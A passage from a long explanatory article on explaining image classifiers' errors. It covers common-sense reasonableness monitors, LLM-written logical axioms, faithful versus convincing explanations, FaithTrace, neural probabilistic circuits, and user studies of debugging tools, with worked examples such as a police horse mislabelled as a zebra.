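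| Officer directing traffic | 85% | 5% | 82% | 10% |
| Cyclists pictured on the back of a vehicle | 5% | 10% | 6% | 90% |

These models are older and mostly small, and newer ones may agree more often. A company that updates the model in its monitor would still have to repeat its tests, much as it would after replacing all of ConceptNet.

### Sentences, rules and axioms

If a model's explanation had a fixed logical form, a program could at least check it. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write such explanations and how doing so affects their performance. They showed each model two, three or four classes, with one or five labelled images per class, then asked it to classify a new image. The images came from four collections, one each of everyday objects, textures, flowers and pets.

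There were five conditions. For the police horse that looks like a zebra, the outputs might be as follows:

- Label only: "zebra".
- Free text: "The animal has stripes on its body, unlike the horses in the examples."
- Features: "striped coat".
- If-then rules: "IF coat = striped THEN zebra", with a rule for each other class and a statement of which rule applies.
- Description-logic axioms: hasVisualFeature(stripes) ⊑ Zebra, and hasVisualFeature(query, stripes).

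Many ontologies are written in description logic, a family of formal languages. The sign ⊑ means that everything on the left belongs to the category on the right, so under the first axiom anything with stripes is a zebra. The second axiom records that the new image shows stripes, and the two together imply "zebra".

The four models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and LLaMA 4 Scout. Average accuracy fell with each step towards formal logic, but most of the fall came from Qwen, the smallest dense model of the group:

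| Form of explanation | All four models | Qwen3 VL 8B | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 93.8% | 95.1% | 93.3% |
| Free text | 93.6% | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| Features | 93.1% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| If-then rules | 92.3% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Axioms | 90.1% | 83.0% | 92.5% |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues state that each model classified 104 images per condition, but their percentages and standard errors fit 288. If 288 is right, free text led to two fewer correct answers out of 1,152, too small a difference to show that it reduces accuracy. The title's claim is well supported for one small model but weakly supported for the other three. None of those three lost as much as one percentage point between the bare-label and axiom conditions, and LLaMA gained slightly.

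The form had a larger effect on the quality of the explanations. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, graded them from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including these:

| Criterion | Free text | Features | If-then rules | Axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims are visible in the image | 4.46 | 4.81 | 4.77 | 4.40 |
| Details are specific | 3.73 | 3.81 | 4.14 | 2.85 |
| Features separate the class from the others | 3.69 | 3.62 | 3.91 | 3.10 |
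| Output follows the instructions | 4.70 | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Reasoning is coherent | 4.84 | 4.89 | 4.72 | 2.97 |

If-then rules look like the best compromise because they have the most specific and distinctive features and lose only a little accuracy. The axioms usually mentioned things that were in the image but often failed to connect them into an argument. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suspect that developers have not trained these models to write formal logic while classifying.

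The instructions may have added to the problem. They explain "Class1 ⊑ hasVisualFeature(F1)" as meaning that images of the class "tend to have" the feature, but the axiom allows no exceptions. A model that followed this explanation could write a false axiom. For example, if all the roses in the examples were red, it could write that every rose is red.

The grades also warrant some caution because the judge did not receive the labelled examples. Three researchers graded 192 of the explanations, and their average grades correlated fairly well (above 0.6) with the judge's on six of the nine criteria.

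### A valid derivation that the model may not have used

Formal validity alone is not evidence that a model used an explanation, because validity depends only on what the axioms state. Suppose one model labels the police horse "zebra" because of the stripes, and another because the low sun makes the street look like dry grassland. Both could write the same two axioms about stripes. A logic reasoner would accept both derivations, but only the first model's would describe what caused its label.

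The scores of Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suggest that coherent axioms are not even a sign of a correct label. Under the axiom condition, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.21 with how well the stated features separated the classes, compared with 0.30 to 0.35 for the other forms of explanation. An explanation that names distinctive features is therefore mild evidence that the label is right, but this could be true whether or not the model relied on those features.

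Other tests have found mismatches between written reasoning and final answers. *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,340 questions about images and videos and found their reasoning much less accurate than their answers. False statements about what an image showed were common but rarely accompanied a wrong answer. If a model writes that there are three cups but then correctly answers that there are four, the count it wrote probably did not determine its answer. Some of the false statements may have been irrelevant to the question, so the finding does not show how often a model's answer is independent of its written reasoning.

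In the classification experiment, the instructions put the explanation before the label. The model therefore produces the label from text that includes the explanation, so the explanation can influence the result, unlike Gilpin's post hoc justifications. Qwen's loss of 12 percentage points shows that asking for axioms changed its labels, but not that it derived them from the axioms, since the unfamiliar notation could have disrupted the classification in some other way.

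An engineer can guarantee that the axioms determine the label by having a separate program derive it from them and ignoring the label the model proposes. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, with the axioms as input to a second classifier. For the police horse, the program would output "zebra" because one of the model's axioms was that the animal has stripes, and anyone could check that step. The engineer would still not know why the model had described a shadow as stripes.

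## Does the explanation report the classifier's own reasoning?

Deriving a label from written axioms explains only the last step of the classification, and most of the other methods explain even less. They give reasons for or against a label, but a reason can be good even if the classifier didn't use it.

### Faithful and convincing explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what caused the output, whether or not people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ask researchers to distinguish more clearly between the criteria an explanation should meet. They write about language-processing software, but faithful and convincing explanations are also easy to confuse in image classification, because someone who reads a good reason for a label may well assume the classifier used it.

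An explanation can be convincing without being faithful to the network's reasoning, and vice versa. A complete list of a network's calculations would be entirely faithful, but it would persuade nobody. According to Gilpin, ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned numbers and performs about ten billion operations per image. She also reviews networks that add a "because" sentence to their answers. Developers train the sentence generators on large collections of human-written explanations, so the training rewards sentences that a person would write, whether or not the network used the reason they give. One such system did well in evaluations of user trust, although it generates the sentence only after the network has produced its answer. Gilpin's own survey of 100 people likewise measured only how convincing the monitors' sentences were.

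Jacovi and Goldberg think a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness may be unrealistically strict, and they propose judging it by degree instead. A graded standard suits perception systems, where an explanation may accurately describe the last step of a calculation but omit the earlier steps.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against explaining opaque models where the stakes are high. She expects such explanations to perpetuate bad practices and perhaps cause great harm, and she wants engineers to build interpretable models from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states her proposal as a rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect lives unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. It adds that black boxes would rarely, if ever, meet this condition.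 One reason is that a company that has tried ten interpretable models without success has not proved that an eleventh would fail.

### Two classifiers with the same label

A short argument supports the suspicion that a monitor's explanation is not faithful to the classifier:

1. A monitor receives only the classifier's output.
2. Two classifiers can give the same output for different causes.
3. The monitor then gives the same explanation for both.
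4. Its explanation therefore cannot identify which cause operated.

Take again the police horse that one classifier labels "zebra" because of the stripes and another because the low sun makes the street look like dry grass. Suppose both classifiers detect both features and count each as 1 if present and 0 if absent, but weight them differently:

- stripe classifier: raw number for "zebra" = 3 × stripes + 1 × grass
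- grass classifier: raw number for "zebra" = 1 × stripes + 3 × grass

Both arrive at 4. If "horse" gets 2 and "dog" gets 1 from both, as in the original example, both report "zebra, 84%", and the monitor objects to both because zebras are wild animals. The difference appears only when someone changes the photograph:

| Photograph | Stripe classifier | Grass classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | zebra (4 against 2) | zebra (4 against 2) |
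| Striped shadow removed | horse (2 against 1) | zebra (3 against 2) |
| Grassy light removed | zebra (3 against 2) | horse (2 against 1) |

The premise that a monitor receives only the output is slightly too strong, because Gilpin allows the log to include context such as the classifier's input, and some language-model monitors receive the photograph too. The monitor still can't use the photograph to tell the two classifiers' reasoning apart, because both received the same one. It would need information about what happened between the photograph and the label. Gilpin's design deliberately omits that information, and she points out that her methods work even if one of the subsystems is a human, so a passenger who typed "zebra" into the log would get the same objection as the two networks.

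A series of outputs contains more information. If the horse walks out of the shadow while the light stays the same, the stripe classifier changes its label to "horse" and the grass classifier does not. The vision monitor in the Tempe example compared labels over time only to detect changes. It had no rule for relating a change to anything in the scene.

Two classifiers can give a single photograph the same label for different reasons, as the two formulas show. This becomes harder as the number of photographs grows. If the classifiers agreed on every possible image, including every edited one, no change to a photograph could reveal a difference between them. They might still calculate their labels differently, but this would matter only to someone who wanted to alter the network's internals. Real tests cover far fewer images. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*,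 warn that a model built to explain a black box can perform about as well as the black box while relying on entirely different features.

The remaining premise, that the monitor explains both labels identically, holds exactly for rules and triples. A language model might produce two different texts for the same label, but the difference would come from the model's random sampling, not from the classifier.

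The conclusion follows, although it is easy to overstate. An explanation that cannot distinguish between causes might still name the right one by luck or from general experience. If 70% of earlier "zebra" errors came from striped shadows, an engineer can guess "striped shadow" and expect to be right 70% of the time. The monitor's explanation does not improve the guess. It depends only on the output and stored knowledge, so

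P(cause | output, explanation) = P(cause | output),

and the 70% is the same before and after the engineer reads that zebras are wild animals.

### When a justification is enough

Gilpin's definitions answer part of this objection well. She defines a justification as a description of whether something is right or reasonable, and an explanation as a justification that also describes causes, context or consequences. Her monitors output justifications. "Zebras are wild animals" is a reason to doubt the label regardless of how the network produced it. The whole architecture outputs explanations, so it must meet the stricter definition. In the Tempe case it got the cause wrong, attributing the unstable labels to vision when investigators traced nearly all of them to lidar.

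A monitor's recorded derivation is faithful to the monitor's own verdict because it comes from the process that produced that verdict. Changing a fact can confirm this. If the knowledge base classified a mailbox as an animal, the monitor would accept the claim that a mailbox crossed the street, so the stored category is a cause of the monitor's rejecting that claim. The finished sentence can be less faithful than the record, as when Gilpin's script left out the rule against sudden stops. There is much less reason to trust a language-model monitor's explanation, because the text may not describe what led to the verdict. Whether the explanation reports the system's own reasoning is then as open a question for the monitor as for the classifier.

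Whether a justification is enough depends on what it is used for. A car deciding whether to act on the label "zebra" needs an estimate of how likely the label is to be wrong, and it would discount the label in the same way for the stripe classifier and the grass classifier. Similarly, if the camera system labels a pedestrian a mailbox, the car should slow down for a moving object regardless of what went wrong in the network.

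Repair is different because the best action depends on the cause. The stripe classifier needs training photographs of horses in striped shade, and the grass classifier needs horses in dry fields and low sun. A team that spent its budget on the wrong set might retrain the network, see no improvement and not know why. The cause also helps predict the next error, which is more likely near railings for the stripe classifier and on sunny evenings for the grass classifier.

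A monitor also gives no warning when the classifier is right for a bad reason. Suppose the grass classifier correctly labels a thousand zebras on the savannah, mainly because of the grass. A monitor with suitable rules accepts all the labels, and each justification is true, since zebras live there. The fault becomes visible only when the classifier labels a horse in dry grass as a zebra.

Rudin's objection therefore applies only partly to monitors. A program that rejects labels doesn't have to imitate or describe the black box, so her argument gives little reason to remove the monitor. Harm arises if a manufacturer presents the justification as the classifier's reasoning, or keeps using an opaque classifier because its outputs now come with sensible explanations.

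Gilpin knew that the monitors left this gap. Her thesis describes ongoing work to examine a network's internal representations, model the causal links between them and add that model to a monitor. The monitor could then combine a common-sense justification with an account of what happened inside the network.

### What each method consults

Substituting one classifier for another can test any explanation method. The tester identifies what information the method uses, then looks for two classifiers that match on that information but produce the label through different causes. The more information the method uses, the harder it is to find such a pair.

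| What the method consults | Examples | Classifiers it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs for one scene, sometimes with the image | monitors for scene descriptions, vehicle plans and nuScenes labels; the synthesizer; language-model monitors | any that give this scene the same label |
| Outputs for many images | learned error rules; abduction over six detectors; concept induction on wrong labels; semantic counterfactuals | any that agree on all the images examined |
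| Internal activations | labels for hidden neurons; error rules based on distances between embeddings | any with the same activations that use them differently |
| The computation itself | a separate program that derives the label from axioms | none, for the part of the computation it covers |

A justification should not rest on axioms that a model writes next to its own label, because for an outside reader those axioms are part of the output.

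For methods that use many outputs, the source of the images matters a great deal. Ordinary photographs may never distinguish the stripe classifier from the grass classifier, because nearly all the striped animals in them stand on dry grass. The ontology methods have this weakness. Edited photographs can distinguish the two immediately, as the table of edits shows. Gilpin's review describes two older techniques that work this way. One covers parts of an image in turn and records how the output changes. The other, LIME, runs the classifier on many altered versions of an input and fits a simple linear formula to the results.

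Such a formula is a proxy, a simpler model that stands in for the classifier, and researchers can measure how often the two agree. High agreement can be misleading when the goal is to explain errors. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly and a proxy agrees with it on 950. The 50 disagreements could be exactly the 50 errors, and then the proxy would not match the classifier on any of the errors the engineer wants to explain.

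Consulting activations does not remove this problem. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) explains a label with a debate between two programs. They take turns putting forward features from inside the network, one to support the classifier's top label and the other to support the runner-up. For the police horse, one might put forward a feature for stripes and the other a feature for the shape of the head. To set up the debate, the researchers train a simplified copy of the classifier's final stage. One of their measures of faithfulness is how often this copy outputs the same label as the original when given only the features from the debate.

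An unfaithful copy would usually fail that test, but a copy that passes might still weight stripes and grass differently from the original. Kori and colleagues also ran the method on classifiers with random, untrained weights. This is a sensible check because if the debates looked just as reasonable for an untrained network, they could not be describing anything the trained one had learned. By their measures, the debates were more faithful than conventional explanations.

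### Choosing phrases by their influence

An activation shows that a feature is present in the network, but not how the rest of the network uses it. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) measure this use directly in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*. They divide a classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers z, and a head, which turns z into a raw score for each label. Their method, FaithTrace, looks for phrases describing changes to z that would strongly raise the predicted label's raw score.

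The procedure has five steps:

1. A formula fitted to a fifth of the training images translates z into the number format of CLIP, the network that matches pictures with text.
2. Two language models supply 130 candidate phrases. One receives only the predicted label and writes 100 of them, and the other also receives the image and writes 30.
3. For each phrase, the program calculates the direction in which z would have to move to match the phrase better in CLIP's terms.
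4. It calculates how fast the raw number for the predicted label rises as z starts to move in that direction. This rate is the directional derivative.
5. The phrases with the highest rates become the explanation.

In symbols, the influence of phrase t on label c is ∇g(z) · v, where g is the raw number for c, ∇g(z) lists how sensitive g is to each number in z, and v is the direction for t, scaled to length one. For the two "zebra" classifiers, let z consist of just two numbers, one for stripes and one for grass. The sensitivities are (3, 1) for the stripe classifier and (1, 3) for the grass classifier. If "striped coat" has the direction (1, 0) and "dry grassland" has (0, 1), the influences are as follows:

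| Phrase | Stripe classifier | Grass classifier |
|---|---|---|
| striped coat | 3 | 1 |
| dry grassland | 1 | 3 |

The method improves on a monitor because it can distinguish two classifiers with identical outputs, giving "striped coat" as the explanation for one and "dry grassland" for the other.

However, a feature's influence is not the same as its contribution to a particular label. Suppose the stripe classifier receives a photograph with grass but no stripes. The raw number for "zebra" is then only 1, but if every other label scores less, the output is still "zebra", entirely because of the grass. The sensitivities are unchanged, so "striped coat" still comes first. The head of a standard ResNet is similar, because it is a single linear layer whose sensitivities for a given label are the same for every image. The image has some effect on the ranking, through the 30 phrases based on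 it and the directions, which vary from image to image. Even so, a phrase can rank highly because the network associates it with the label in general.

Yamauchi and colleagues tested the method on 100 misclassified images for each of five classifiers. They compared it with random choices from the same 130 phrases and with two earlier methods, Text-To-Concept and TEXTER, which choose phrases by their similarity to images in CLIP's terms. The table gives the share of chosen phrases whose influence was negative, meaning that a small step towards the phrase would have lowered the raw number for the predicted label:

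| Classifier | Random | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 64.7% | 29.0% | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 71.3% | 25.3% | 18.3% | 0.7% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 59.3% | 26.3% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT | 65.7% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 0.0% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 73.7% | 49.7% | 62.3% | 2.0% |

FaithTrace chooses the phrases with the highest influence, and the test measures influence, so no other method could have done better with the same candidates. The results for the earlier methods are more informative. Between a fifth and three fifths of their phrases counted against the label they were supposed to explain, even though many of those phrases described the image well. An accurate description of an image can therefore be a poor guide to why the classifier chose its label.

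### The jay and the wetland

The classifier labelled one photograph of a jay "little blue heron". Text-To-Concept explained the label with "bird in motion" and TEXTER with "foraging behavior", but either phrase would fit thousands of bird photographs. FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat". Most of the training photographs of little blue herons were taken in wetlands, and Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that the network learned to associate the label with that background.

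This hypothesis is much more useful than "bird in motion", because an engineer could respond by collecting photographs of herons away from water and of other birds beside it. But the evidence for the hypothesis is only moderate. The language model that received only the label "little blue heron" was told to include backgrounds and surroundings, so it may well have supplied "wetland habitat" without any information about this photograph. The phrase could then have scored highly because the network associates herons with wetlands, regardless of what led to the label in this case. Colour is another possible cause, since many jays are blue, as little blue herons are.

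The researchers also moved z by larger amounts, in six steps of increasing size, and measured the change in a confidence score between 0 and 1. "Insertion" moves z towards the phrase and "deletion" moves it away. Dividing their published sums by six gives these average changes:

| Phrase | Rise in confidence on insertion | Fall in confidence on deletion |
|---|---|---|
| wetland habitat | 0.062 | 0.171 |
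| bird in motion | 0.005 | 0.129 |
| foraging behavior | −0.002 | 0.103 |

Insertion separates the phrases clearly, but deletion separates them much less well. Moving away from "bird in motion" lowers confidence in the heron label three quarters as much as moving away from "wetland habitat" does, even though a small step towards "bird in motion" also slightly lowers the raw score for "heron". Perhaps a large enough step in almost any direction lowers the network's confidence in an incorrect label.

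It is also unclear whether the direction for "wetland habitat" represents only habitat. CLIP learned from pictures with text, and many pictures of wetlands include herons or similar birds, so moving towards "wetland" may also mean moving towards long legs and a long bill. Yamauchi and colleagues checked some directions by generating images to match them. "Perched on rock" produced rock-like textures, for example, which supports the general approach but does not show whether the wetland direction also includes features of birds.

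All these calculations start from z, so they leave out how the encoder got from pixels to z. Yamauchi and colleagues did not edit the photograph to test whether the wetland caused the error. Someone could do this by pasting the same jay onto a dry woodland background and other jays into wetlands, then running the classifier on the new images. If the first change removed the error and the second produced new ones, the explanation would be well supported.

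The method can also raise doubt about a correct label. For a photograph that the classifier labelled "goldfish", the method returned "glass aquarium". A monitor would accept that label, since goldfish live in aquariums, but an engineer reading the phrase might want to test the classifier on goldfish in a pond.

### Labels that come from attributes and rules

Another response is to build the classifier so that its explanation is one of the steps that produce the label. Rudin recommends this, and Chen and colleagues do it with neural probabilistic circuits. A neural network first estimates attributes of the image, such as the colour, shape, symbol and text of a traffic sign. A probabilistic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications, then combines these estimates with rules to get a probability for each label. A rule might be that a red circle with a slash is a "no entry"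 sign. The circuit can learn such rules from data, or people can write them.

The probability of a label is

P(label | image) = sum over all combinations of P(label | combination) × P(combination | image),

where a combination gives one value to each attribute. The probability of a combination is the product of the probabilities of its values, because the model assumes that the attributes are independent once the image is given.

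For the police horse, suppose there are two attributes. The network gives a probability of 0.9 for a striped coat and 0.1 for a plain one, and 0.3 for an upright mane and 0.7 for a hanging one. With invented rules, the calculation is:

| Combination | Probability from the image | P(zebra) under the rules | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| striped, upright | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0.270 |
| striped, hanging | 0.63 | 0.8 | 0.504 |
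| plain, upright | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| plain, hanging | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.777, so the output is "zebra, 78%". The combination of a striped coat and a hanging mane contributes the most, and Chen and colleagues call it the most probable explanation. This explanation is faithful in a way that a monitor's justification is not, because it is a term in the sum that gives the label. An engineer can also change an attribute and calculate the result. If the network had been certain of a plain coat, the probability of "zebra" would have been 3%. One published example corrects "horse" to "deer", mainly by raising the probability that the animal is brown.

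The most probable explanation is still incomplete. In the example it accounts for 65% of the total, and with more attributes its share could be small. It also lists every attribute, however little each one matters. For a 30 km/h sign, the explanation is red, circle, text and "30". But Chen and colleagues found that removing the colour or shape attribute from the calculation for traffic signs reduced accuracy only slightly, while removing the symbol or text attribute reduced it sharply.

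This design also helps engineers diagnose errors, because they can compare the attributes with the photograph. If the attributes are wrong, the network that estimates them is at fault. If the attributes are right but the label is wrong, the rules need checking. Chen and colleagues prove that the whole system's error is at most the sum of the individual attribute errors plus twice the circuit's error. For example, if four attributes each have an error of 0.02 and the circuit has an error of 0.01, the total error is at most 0.10.

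Whether the design meets the accuracy condition in Rudin's proposal depends on the task:

| Images | Ordinary network | Circuit learned from data | Circuit with human rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99.94% | 99.89% | 99.94% |
| Pairs of digits to add | 99.06% | 99.17% | 99.19% |
| Animals, 50 kinds | 93.35% | 87.28% | 68.52% |
| Celebrity faces, 127 classes | 36.96% | 33.74% | 31.73% |

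For traffic signs there is no loss of accuracy, so a carmaker would struggle to defend an opaque sign reader under that proposal. But signs have a few standard colours and shapes, and their meaning is often written on them. Animals are harder to classify, and the rules that people wrote reduced accuracy by almost 25 percentage points. Recognising a pedestrian in a dark coat behind a bicycle is probably more like classifying animals than reading signs.

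### Where the attributes come from

The circuit's calculation is open to inspection, but the network that supplies the attributes is opaque. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the network might derive an attribute from the background. They excluded background properties such as "desert" and "forest" from the attributes for animals, which keeps these properties out of the rules, but the network could still use a forest as evidence that an animal is brown.

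The argument about two classifiers therefore also applies to the attributes. Two networks could both give a probability of 0.9 for "striped coat", one because of the shadow on the horse and the other because of the railing beside it. The circuit would produce the same label and explanation for both. Its explanation is faithful to the steps from the attributes to the label, but it doesn't cover how the network got from the pixels to the attributes.

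Training may make the attributes less trustworthy. Chen and colleagues first train the attribute network on correct attributes, then adjust the whole system to give correct labels. On the animals, this last stage raised accuracy from 68.5% to 87.3% for the learned circuit, and from 23.5% to 68.5% for the human rules. But it rewards only correct labels, so the "brown" attribute could stop indicating whether the animal is brown. If a higher probability of "brown" turns "horse" into "deer", the network could learn to raise that probability whenever it detects antlers. Labeling would improve, and the explanation "because it is brown" would still describe the calculation accurately, but it would mislead readers about the animal's color.

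Chen and colleagues run a related check, comparing the most probable explanations with the true attributes. The two matched in close to 100% of cases, except for the animal classifier with human rules, which did noticeably worse. This suggests that the explanations usually name the right attributes, but the check includes only images with correct labels, so it provides no evidence about errors. A correct attribute can also come from the wrong part of the picture, as when a brown forest floor leads to "brown" for a deer that really is brown.

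An engineer would have to test the attribute network like any other classifier, by changing the photograph, but the attributes make these tests more specific. Suppose removing the shadow lowers the probability of "striped coat" from 0.9 to almost zero, and removing the railing does not. The engineer then knows that the network needs to learn to distinguish striped coats from striped shadows, and does not need to change the rules about zebras.

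## Do the explanations help people find and fix faults?

An engineer who discovers that a network confuses striped shadows with striped coats still has to correct the network and make sure that the correction worked. Programmers call the whole process debugging. It consists of several tasks, and an explanation that helps with one may be useless for another:

| Task | What could help |
|---|---|
| Notice that an output is wrong | verdicts from reasonableness monitors and language-model monitors; learned error rules |
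| Locate the faulty component | a monitor's recorded derivation; a comparison of several sensors; the attributes in a probabilistic circuit |
| Name the cause | concept induction, semantic counterfactuals and influential phrases, as guesses to test with edited photographs |
| Choose a repair | facts and rules that an engineer can edit; a confirmed cause, if the classifier is at fault |
| Check the repair | new test cases |

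Monitors can help people notice errors, if false alarms are rare enough, and find faults in the monitors' own facts and rules. Their justifications can't identify the cause of a classifier's error, because they are not faithful explanations of how the classifier reached its output. An explanation of the original error also can't show whether a repair worked, because it describes the system before the change.

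### A traffic cone that is too tall

In the nuScenes experiment, Gilpin's system objected to a traffic cone because it was too tall. She knew the reason, since her own program had relabelled a pedestrian. An engineer who gets the same alarm from a working car has at least six possible sources to consider:

| Source | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | the "cone" is a pedestrian | look at the photograph |
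| Wrong size estimate | an ordinary cone has a box 1.64 metres tall | compare the box with the lidar points and with the boxes in neighbouring frames |
| Parser fault | the triple for height contains some other number | compare the triple with the detector's raw output |
| Missing or false fact | the stored height limit for cones is too low | compare the limit with the measured heights of real cones |
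| Bad rule | the rule compares the height with the limit for width | give the rule hand-written triples for an ordinary cone |
| Unusual but real object | an oversized cone advertises a shop | confirm both the label and the height after the other checks find nothing |

Parser faults are easy to introduce. The coordinates that Gilpin prints for one traffic cone end in 2.15, so a parser that mistook the third coordinate for the height would report a cone over two metres tall. A program can compare triples with raw output, so this is a sensible check to run early. Without it, someone comparing a triple with the photograph could blame the detector for the parser's mistake. If the photograph shows a pedestrian and the detector's output was "pedestrian", but the triple has a different label, the parser introduced the error.

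Counting alarms narrows the search further. If the monitor flags 190 of 200 cones, the fault probably lies in the parser, the stored fact or the rule, because all the cones share these. If it flags only one cone, the cause is more likely to be a wrong label, a wrong box or an unusual cone.

The recorded derivation saves time if it identifies the height limit and the rule. Gilpin's printed explanation instead includes the sentence "There is no commonsense supporting this judgement." A reader can't tell from this whether the object exceeds a height limit in the knowledge base or the knowledge base has no information about the height of cones.

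The wording can also suggest a bad repair. Someone who reads "too tall" might raise the limit for cones to 1.7 metres. The alarm would stop, but the monitor would also accept most pedestrians up to that height whom the detector mislabels as cones. To catch this mistake, the engineer has to rerun the monitor on mislabelled pedestrians as well as real cones.

### When people do not know what to look for

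The people who gave the monitors' sentences a mean rating of 3.94 were not debugging a system. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing debugging in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious signal is a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. In their opening example, a network detects arthritis in knee X-rays by relying on a hospital's tag in the image.

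The researchers deliberately built networks with this kind of fault by adding a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm the fault, they added the same signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the output changed to the class trained with that signal. They called a network "spurious" if the output changed more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it changed less than 10% of the time for every signal.

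They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to assess classifiers of dog breeds. Some participants received one of three kinds of explanation:

- SmoothGrad, a heat map of the pixels that matter most to the output;
- TCAV, a measure of how much a label depends on a concept that the user has specified, such as stripes;
- a ranking of the training images by their influence on the output.

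The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and left the other uninformed. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for use. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Spurious, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
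| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that, without a warning, no method led people to reject the spurious networks. With a warning, only TCAV did, and it can test only concepts that somebody has thought of. The median ratings are slightly more favourable. Among people who were not warned, those with heat maps or TCAV rated the spurious networks one point below the normal ones, while those with no explanation rated them equally. This difference might prompt an engineer to investigate, but it does not identify the fault. The ranked images lowered the ratings of both kinds of network, so they seem to have made unwarned people more cautious without helping them tell the two apart.

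Heat maps can also cause false alarms. On images with a tag, the maps for normal networks resembled the ideal map for a network that relies on the tag. Their similarity scores were between 0.41 and 0.81, while unrelated photographs score below 0.005. An engineer who trusted such a map could spend weeks removing tags that the network ignores.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It compares explanations of spurious and normal networks, and argues that some methods may be effective even when the spurious signal is unknown. But an engineer usually has only one network and no normal copy, and may not notice anything wrong in its explanations even if they differ measurably from a normal network's.

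### Ratings and measured performance since 2025

Many newer debugging tools produce text, but their evaluations often measure something easier than debugging. *HiBug2* (2025) describes a tool that groups a classifier's errors into "slices", sets of images that share attributes. Four practitioners used it and an earlier tool on a bear-species classifier, and all four preferred the new tool on all four criteria. On any one criterion, four people choosing at random would all pick the new tool one time in 16. More importantly, the published scores count preferences, not the faults participants found or repaired.

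*VISLIX* (2025) presents a similar tool for object detectors. One model processes parts of each image, and a language model explains each missed or falsely detected object, then summarises the explanations for a slice. This could help an engineer name a cause, but the paper acknowledges that individual explanations can be inconsistent or wrong. A fluent summary of several wrong explanations may also persuade an engineer more than any one of them would.

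In *Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning for Failure-Resilient Embodied Agent* (2025), 15 people compared explanations of a robot's failures. A language model wrote some of them from differences between scene graphs, which are much like sets of triples. Each evaluator was given the true cause and chose the explanation that matched it better. This tests whether an explanation is accurate, but not whether it helps someone find the cause, because the evaluators already knew it.

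*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) tested how well non-experts notice a classifier's errors by asking them to judge whether its outputs were correct. The explanations were similar examples, not sentences. People judged more accurately when the examples were chosen with the paper's new method than with the alternative, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). The study compared two kinds of explanation, so it does not show how much either improves on having none.

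*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which people learned to predict a classifier's outputs. In one, the researchers used photographs of huskies and wolves to bias the classifier, so general knowledge of the animals was a poor guide to its labels. One group received uninformative explanations, to test whether any explanation would help simply by making people pay more attention. Those explanations made people's predictions worse, so an engineer may be better off with no explanation than with a bad one.

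Yamauchi and colleagues obtained the phrase "wetland habitat" for the mislabelled jay. It would also take a trial to find out whether reading such phrases helps engineers choose better training photographs.

### Sentences made from a robot's triples

The experiments closest to a test of triple-based justifications involve robots that fail to pick things up. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), participants tried to identify the cause of six simulated failures and suggest a solution without any explanation, then received explanations for twelve more. Practice could account for some of the improvement, because everyone did the unexplained cases first and got an accuracy score after each explained case. Comparing people who receive different explanations avoids this problem.

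In *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, Das and Chernova (2021) then built sentences directly from triples. A neural network turns an image of a household scene into a scene graph, with triples such as (credit card, underneath, newspaper). A template inserts the triples about the target object into a sentence, such as "The robot could not pick up the credit card because it is underneath a newspaper." From the earlier kind of explanation, people would learn only that something hides the card.

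A complete list of the triples can hide the relevant ones. An average image contains 13 objects and about 30 relations, and most of the relations have nothing to do with the failure. Das and Chernova therefore trained a program to compare the triples in pairs and rank them by how well they describe the cause. A monitor that reports every rule that fired could hide the important one in the same way.

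In a study with 90 participants, people were significantly better at identifying failures and helping the robot recover with the new explanations than with the earlier ones. This is good evidence that ordinary people can act on sentences made from triples. However, the network was given the correct boxes and object labels and had to predict the relations, which it did with 84.9% accuracy. The robot's problem was also a real obstacle in the scene, so someone who reads about the newspaper can lift it. But the explanation "the cone is too tall" leaves six possible sources of the error, several of them in the software.

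There appears to be no published controlled trial of whether triple-based justifications help people debug a classifier. They plausibly help with some tasks, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Turning an objection into a repair

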